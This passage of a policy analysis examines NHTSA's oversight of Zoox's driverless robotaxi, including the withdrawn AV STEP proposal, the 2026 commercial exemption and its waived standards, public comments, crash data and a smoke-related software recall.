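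Zoox's robotaxi fitted that description well. But when Zoox applied in June 2025, the only part of the plan in effect was the eligibility of American-built vehicles, which NHTSA had granted in its April letter and would apply case by case. Zoox had quoted the proposal on commercial activity, and NHTSA's reply cited the proposal when interpreting section 30114(a), but the agency still barred fares.

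These positions are consistent because NHTSA had offered to allow some commercial activity within a program with independent assessment and public reporting, while Zoox was asking for an exemption outside any such program. AV STEP would have filled the resulting gap between the free demonstration and the full commercial exemption.

### AV STEP and the Zoox letter compared

| | AV STEP proposal | Zoox letter |
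|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Every company that joined, including those with compliant cars | Zoox |
| Independent assessment | Required with every application | None in the public text |
| Regular reports | Periodic, with some measures proposed by the applicant | Monthly and annual, on terms set by NHTSA |
| Incident reports | Triggered by specified events | Due in one or five business days, depending on the incident |
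| Publication | A list of participants, most basic facts, and much of the reported information | The letter itself, with parts withheld |
| Duration | Set for each company | One year |
| Number of vehicles | Set for each company and adjustable | At first, no more than 50 at once |
| Remote driving | Brief moves after the car begins a safe stop, and any other use NHTSA approved | Short operations such as recovery |
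| Fares | Some commercial operations possible | None |

AV STEP and Zoox's terms both include incident reporting, control over where the cars run, limits on remote driving, and NHTSA's power to suspend or revoke permission. Zoox's rules on weather, children and warnings to riders have no exact counterpart in this comparison, but NHTSA could have put similar terms in a Final Determination Letter. On these points, the two differ mostly in form.

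The most important losses from AV STEP's withdrawal are the independent assessment and the commitment to publish. NHTSA may have asked Zoox for a safety case while reviewing its request, but the public letter does not require one, and outsiders cannot tell how the agency judged the software. AV STEP would also have put every participant under the same published regulation, whereas individual letters allow NHTSA to ask more or less of the next applicant without explaining why.

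### Objections from industry and safety groups

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation agreed in its comments (Auto Innovators, 2025) that the program should ensure safe testing and deployment and give NHTSA data for future rules, but it thought that questions about equity, access, labor and the workforce were secondary and could wait. It also warned that for most potential applicants the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the benefits of participating, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which quotes comments that NHTSA cited when it withdrew the proposal. The ACES Mobility Coalition, another industry group, saw "unnecessary reporting burdens and new operational restrictions" and no meaningful benefit.

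The industry's complaint is persuasive for companies with compliant cars. They could already operate and charge fares, so AV STEP required more paperwork and offered them only a better reputation. The complaint is less persuasive for a company like Zoox, which needed an exemption and stood to gain a chance to earn revenue.

The National Safety Council, a nonprofit safety group, wanted NHTSA to make the program mandatory. It argued that novel and "unproven" technology should not run on public roads, where conditions are unpredictable. The proposal's main weakness was that it was voluntary. It could not bind a company that had compliant cars and declined to join, and the companies with the most to hide had the least reason to volunteer. But a mandatory program would have been so different that NHTSA would probably have had to issue a new proposal.

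### The withdrawal

The proposal outlasted the change of administration by well over a year. Sidley described it as "still technically pending" in the Transportation Department's Spring 2025 regulatory agenda. NHTSA withdrew it in a Federal Register notice of June 26, 2026. (The law firms' accounts differ on dates. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) puts the withdrawal on June 25, and Crowell & Moring misdates the proposal itself to January 2026.)

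In the notice's abstract, NHTSA attributed the withdrawal to its reevaluation of the proposal, the comments, and its progress on other ADS initiatives. In passages that Crowell & Moring quoted, NHTSA explained that it had meant to oversee "a substantial volume of ADS operations", but industry comments persuaded it that participation would be "minimal". It also noted that commenters had raised concerns about the independent assessor, which it considered an essential element of the program. Some companies wanted a uniform federal program, while others supported state-by-state oversight. AV STEP would have left state law in force and required participants to obey it.

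NHTSA added that it was meeting AV STEP's goals by expanding AVEP, speeding up the process for commercial exemptions, and amending the Standing General Order on crash reporting.

The prediction of sparse participation is plausible for compliant cars, given what the trade groups had said, but it doesn't explain as well why NHTSA dropped the exemption process. In January 2025, the agency had written that companies needing exemptions would have "clear incentives" to join. It had also designed the exemption process to work without the rest of AV STEP, so it could have finalized that process alone. But by 2026, NHTSA was already granting such exemptions to American-built vehicles by letter, so it needed a rule less.

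The substitutes are also better at speeding up exemptions than at informing the public, the goal NHTSA put first in the proposal's summary. None of the three brings back the public list of operations, and the amended crash-reporting order lets companies ask to keep more details confidential. The order does improve on AV STEP in one way, because companies with compliant cars cannot opt out of it. NHTSA is also working on an incident-reporting regulation for ADS and Level 2 systems, according to Venable.

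## The July 2026 exemption for paid rides and the dispute over evidence

On August 22, 2025, Zoox applied for permission to offer paid rides, less than three weeks after NHTSA had granted it a demonstration exemption that prohibited charging fares. NHTSA approved the application eleven months later. Safety advocates and transport unions objected that Zoox had not shown how safely its cars drive. NHTSA chose to address that question mainly by supervising the cars once they were in service.

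### From application to grant

NHTSA's *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2025), a notice dated September 25, was the first public step. NHTSA then asked for more information about the vehicle's design, automated driving system and operations. Zoox answered in January 2026 and added an owner's manual, a rescue sheet and training material for first responders. On March 11, NHTSA opened a 30-day comment period with a notice in the Federal Register (2026) and received about 120 comments. Zoox had claimed confidentiality for parts of its materials, so the public could read only redacted versions.

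NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption, which runs from July 31, 2026, through July 31, 2028. It found that compliance would prevent Zoox from selling or commercially deploying a car at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

In a Reuters story, Roy (2026) called the approval "a first for the autonomous ride industry". It was the first commercial exemption for a self-driving car that carries passengers, and Zoox's car can reach 75 mph. NHTSA had already given a commercial exemption to Nuro, a delivery company, in February 2020, for a vehicle that carried goods but no people and went no faster than 25 mph. That exemption covered mirror, windshield and backup camera requirements in FMVSS No. 500, the standard for low-speed vehicles.

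### The eight standards

NHTSA waived certain requirements in eight standards and left the rest of each in force. It also plans to amend most of the eight, according to its announcement of the grant, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

| FMVSS | Subject | NHTSA's plans for the standard, as of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No. 103 | Windshield defrosting and defogging | Proposed to except cars without manual controls |
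| No. 104 | Windshield wiping and washing | Proposed to except cars without manual controls |
| No. 108 | Lamps and reflectors | Intends to amend |
| No. 111 | Rear visibility | Intends to amend the rules on mirrors and rearview displays |
| No. 135 | Brakes | Proposed separate provisions for cars without manual controls |
| No. 201 | Occupant protection in interior impact | Intends to amend the rules on sun visors and warning labels |
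| No. 205 | Glazing (window glass) | None announced |
| No. 208 | Occupant crash protection | Intends to amend the rules on sun visors and warning labels |

The waivers of Nos. 201 and 208, which are crash-protection standards, probably concern sun visors and the airbag warnings printed on them, since those are what NHTSA plans to change and Zoox filed a sample airbag label with its application. The waiver of No. 205 is more concerning. NHTSA's inspectors found in 2024 that Zoox's windshields were not made of the required type of glass, and the agency has probably now excused this.

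The exemption from the wiper standard is easy to justify. FMVSS No. 104 requires powered wipers and a washer to clear the parts of the windshield a driver looks through, but nobody looks through Zoox's windshield to drive. In its proposal to amend the standard, NHTSA reasoned that excepting cars without manual controls would maintain the current level of safety. By that reasoning, Zoox's passengers are no less safe without wipers. The closest equivalent of a wiper on this car is whatever keeps rain and dirt off the sensors, which no FMVSS covers.

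Rear visibility is more difficult. FMVSS No. 111 requires mirrors and a camera that shows the driver the area directly behind the car when reversing. A driverless car still needs to detect what is beside and behind it. Zoox's sensors cover every side of the car, which can drive with either end in front, and give a wider view than mirrors do. But Zoox's software also has to recognize a child or a cyclist, which mirrors and backup cameras leave to a person.

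NHTSA Administrator Jonathan Morrison told Reuters that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle". The statute requires a comparison of the overall safety of Zoox's vehicle and a compliant one, not a separate showing for each standard, so a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another.

### A fixed grant with revisable terms

NHTSA had seldom attached terms to commercial exemptions, and when it did, they applied unchanged for the life of the vehicles. In June 2025, the agency told manufacturers that fixed terms are hard to write for an automated driving system (ADS) because its operations change as the technology matures (NHTSA, 2025). Fixed terms would soon be too strict if written for a few slow cars in one neighborhood, or too loose at the start if written for a large fleet.

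The agency therefore split its decision into two documents. The grant waives the standards and permanently requires the vehicles to operate under NHTSA's oversight. The operational authorization sets where and how they may run. NHTSA issues the first authorization with the grant so the company can start work immediately. The company can later ask to add places or capabilities, and NHTSA can change the terms if a safety problem appears.

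NHTSA based this arrangement on its practice under AVEP. Zoox's 2025 demonstration letter had similarly set out approved routes and required the company to ask before changing how the cars operated.

NHTSA promised in its *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* to put each authorization in the public docket. It also said it would seek the applicant's views on the conditions before granting an exemption. Outsiders could comment on Zoox's application, but they will probably have no formal chance to comment if Zoox asks to expand to another city.

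NHTSA can end the exemption altogether only if it finds that the exemption no longer serves the public interest and the aims of the safety statute, or that the company obtained it with false or misleading information. Anyone may petition NHTSA to end it. Tightening an authorization looks much easier, so NHTSA would probably do that first.

Zoox may not sell the cars to the public. All remote operators must be in the United States. Zoox must publish maps of where the cars run, whereas NHTSA withheld the routes in the demonstration letter. Zoox must also report crashes and inappropriate stops on roads, among other things.

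Press reports differ on how many cars the exemption allows. *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026), an Associated Press story, gave the limit as 2,500 over two years. Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* gave it as 5,000, which is correct because Zoox had asked for 2,500 in each 12-month period and NHTSA announced a limit of 2,500 "annually". Even the higher limit could eventually constrain Zoox, because Amazon hopes to build as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year.

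### Cars built before the grant

A commercial exemption generally covers only vehicles built on or after the day it takes effect. Under that limit, Zoox would have had to build new cars for paid rides, even if they were identical to the ones in its demonstration fleet. NHTSA avoided this by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule lets the administrator extend an exemption to vehicles that a company has already built.

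The change makes sense for Zoox, whose existing cars NHTSA had been watching for a year. It also lowers the risk for a company that builds a noncompliant fleet first and asks for permission afterwards, which is close to what NHTSA criticized Zoox for in 2025. Such a company still cannot put the cars on the road without some kind of exemption, and the administrator can refuse to include them.

### What the commenters wanted

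Many of Zoox's supporters saw the exemption as a way to learn. The R Street Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, argued that exemptions let regulators gather safety data from real roads. The American Council of the Blind (2026) supported Zoox on the understanding that NHTSA would monitor safety strictly.

MEMA (2026), a trade association for vehicle suppliers, doesn't usually comment on individual applications, but did so here because it thought many of the standards assumed designs that newer vehicles no longer have. Its members make sensors and automated driving systems, so they stood to gain from a grant, but MEMA's support depended on evidence that the car was at least as safe as a compliant one. It also asked NHTSA to explain how it judges this for unusual vehicles, using transparent and objective criteria.

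MEMA's description of the law was based on the ground for developing or testing a new safety feature. Zoox had applied on a different ground, which required it to show that the whole car was already as safe as a compliant one. The prospect of useful data can help show that an exemption is in the public interest, but it can't replace evidence that the car is already that safe.

The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transport unions, asked NHTSA to reject the application. It said Zoox had given too little detail about the places, weather and traffic in which the cars could drive safely, and it worried about hacking and about passengers trapped after a crash. It also objected to "governing by exemption", and cited NHTSA's advice that a company with a radically different design might do better to petition for a new rule. It is reasonable to object to granting exemptions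 before writing new rules, although NHTSA was by then also working on new rules.

If NHTSA did approve the application, the unions wanted Zoox to keep control of the cars at all times and get advance approval for any change to their operating limits. They also asked for reports on malfunctions and remote interventions. The ban on sales and the operational authorizations partly meet these requests.

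The sharpest criticism came from Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, who told the Associated Press that Zoox had made many promises but "there really was no data behind the promises". In *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce took nearly the opposite view, crediting the application with extensive data on the vehicle's design. Both could be right, since a company can document its brakes and sensors thoroughly without showing how often its software makes mistakes. Some of the missing data may also be in the parts of the application that Zoox redacted.

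### Whether the car's safety includes its driving

In effect, NHTSA judged the equipment before granting the exemption and left much of its control over the driving until afterwards. Morrison said the equipment was good enough, but told Reuters that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the ADS would "operate appropriately". The agency would adjust the exemption's conditions according to how the cars behaved, and could withdraw the exemption over major safety issues.

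There is a good argument for this approach. Under the statute, NHTSA compares Zoox's car with a nonexempt one, and no FMVSS specifies how well a nonexempt car must drive. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can put new software into a compliant car without asking NHTSA first. If NHTSA had refused Zoox for lack of driving data, it would have held Zoox to a test that Waymo never had to pass, only because Zoox's car has no mirrors or pedals.

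The weakness is that equipment and driving are hard to separate in this car. Zoox can show that its brakes stop the car without addressing how the software chooses a route, but the ADS itself replaces the mirrors. Evidence that the software reliably recognizes people and vehicles behind the car is therefore part of the case for waiving No. 111, and Advocates was right to ask for it. NHTSA also had to find that the exemption was in the public interest, which allowed it to consider driving directly.

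### Crash counts without mileage

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, ran into a similar lack of data when it tried to compare robotaxis with human drivers. Companies must report even some minor crashes under the Standing General Order, so IIHS first estimated which ones a human driver would have had to report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reported that only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged were likely to meet that standard. Waymo vehicles were involved in 89 of these, vehicles from the now-closed Cruise in 50, and Zoox vehicles in 10.

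IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, and it was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot tell how often the other companies' vehicles crash.

Dividing Zoox's ten crashes by the nearly two million driverless miles it has claimed would not give a reliable crash rate, because the crashes may include some in test cars with a safety driver, and the two figures may cover different periods. Even with the right mileage, ten crashes are so few that chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about half to nearly twice the calculated one.

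According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), IIHS wants NHTSA to make all companies disclose their mileage, and Waymo supports better reporting. NHTSA could require this of Zoox through an operational authorization, without a new rule. The agency already received monthly mileage under the demonstration exemption, so it could probably calculate a rate itself.

### The smoke recall

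On June 20, 2026, less than six weeks before the grant, an empty Zoox car came upon a fire that firefighters had not yet cordoned off. Heavy smoke hid the scene. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote assistant then guided it out in reverse, and first responders put cones across two of the three lanes.

Zoox reported the incident to NHTSA on June 25, within the five business days that the demonstration letter allowed for less serious incidents. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed on July 8, recalled the software on all 105 of its driverless cars on public roads. The software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox took extra interim steps to keep the cars away from active fires, and by July 16, when it updated the report, it had installed new software on the cars. It found no injuries and no other event of this kind.

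Zoox discovered that its software could not recognize heavy smoke after one of its cars drove into a fire scene, where firefighters might have been standing in its path. NHTSA had forbidden the cars to operate in heavy smoke, but the rule was of little use if the software could not detect it. Critics can fairly point out that a review of mirrors and wipers would miss this kind of problem.

The episode also supports NHTSA's view that it can control how the cars drive by supervising the company. The agency learned of the incident within five days and discussed it with Zoox, and the cars had new software 25 days after the incident. Because there was no crash, the Standing General Order would not have required a company with compliant robotaxis to report the same incident. NHTSA therefore knew more about this failure than it might have about a similar one at Waymo.

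But one well-handled incident does not show how many others went unnoticed, and Zoox concluded from its own review that the incident was unique. Roy also reported that the recall followed a letter from Morrison to the whole industry about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of first responders. NHTSA granted the exemption three weeks after Zoox filed the recall.

### Paid rides and the next applicants

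Even with the federal exemption, Zoox needed state and local approval to charge for rides, and at the end of July it was still working with regulators in Nevada and California on the requirements, according to Smart Cities Dive. Paid rides began in Las Vegas in August 2026. Approval is slower in California because a company needs deployment permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission before it can charge for driverless rides.

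Other companies may follow Zoox. NHTSA is reviewing an application from Robomart for a low-speed vehicle with no driver on board. Tesla has started building its Cybercab, which also lacks human controls, but as of July it had not said how it would get regulatory approval.

### Rules that could replace the exemptions

NHTSA expects that once it has amended the standards, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary". Whether Zoox still needs one depends partly on No. 205, the standard for glass. The July announcement listed planned or proposed changes to the other seven waived standards but not to this one, so Zoox might have to fit different windows or keep asking for exemptions. If Zoox applies to renew its current exemption at least 60 days before it expires, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides.

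The amendments would also remove much of NHTSA's control. Cars built under the 2026 grant remain subject to its terms for life, but Zoox could certify later cars itself, as any other manufacturer does. These later cars would need no operational authorization, and Zoox would not have to publish maps of where they ran or keep their remote operators in the United States.

To address this, NHTSA plans to write performance standards for the ADS itself. Morrison expects the first of them by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. That schedule looks tight. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million research consortium, A2SCEND, to gather data for the standards. The consortium was announced in July 2026, so it would normally finish after the administration leaves office.

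An international model already exists in the United Nations regulation on automated driving, which the United States voted with Europe, China and Japan to adopt in June 2026. According to NHTSA's summary, the draft's requirements included a safety management system and a valid safety case. These may be hard to turn into an FMVSS, which must set objective requirements that manufacturers can test their own vehicles against. Competent reviewers can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing.

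NHTSA has already proposed several of the equipment amendments, while the ADS standards are at an early stage. If NHTSA finishes the amendments first, companies will not need an exemption to sell rides in cars without steering wheels or pedals, and no federal standard will cover how those cars drive.
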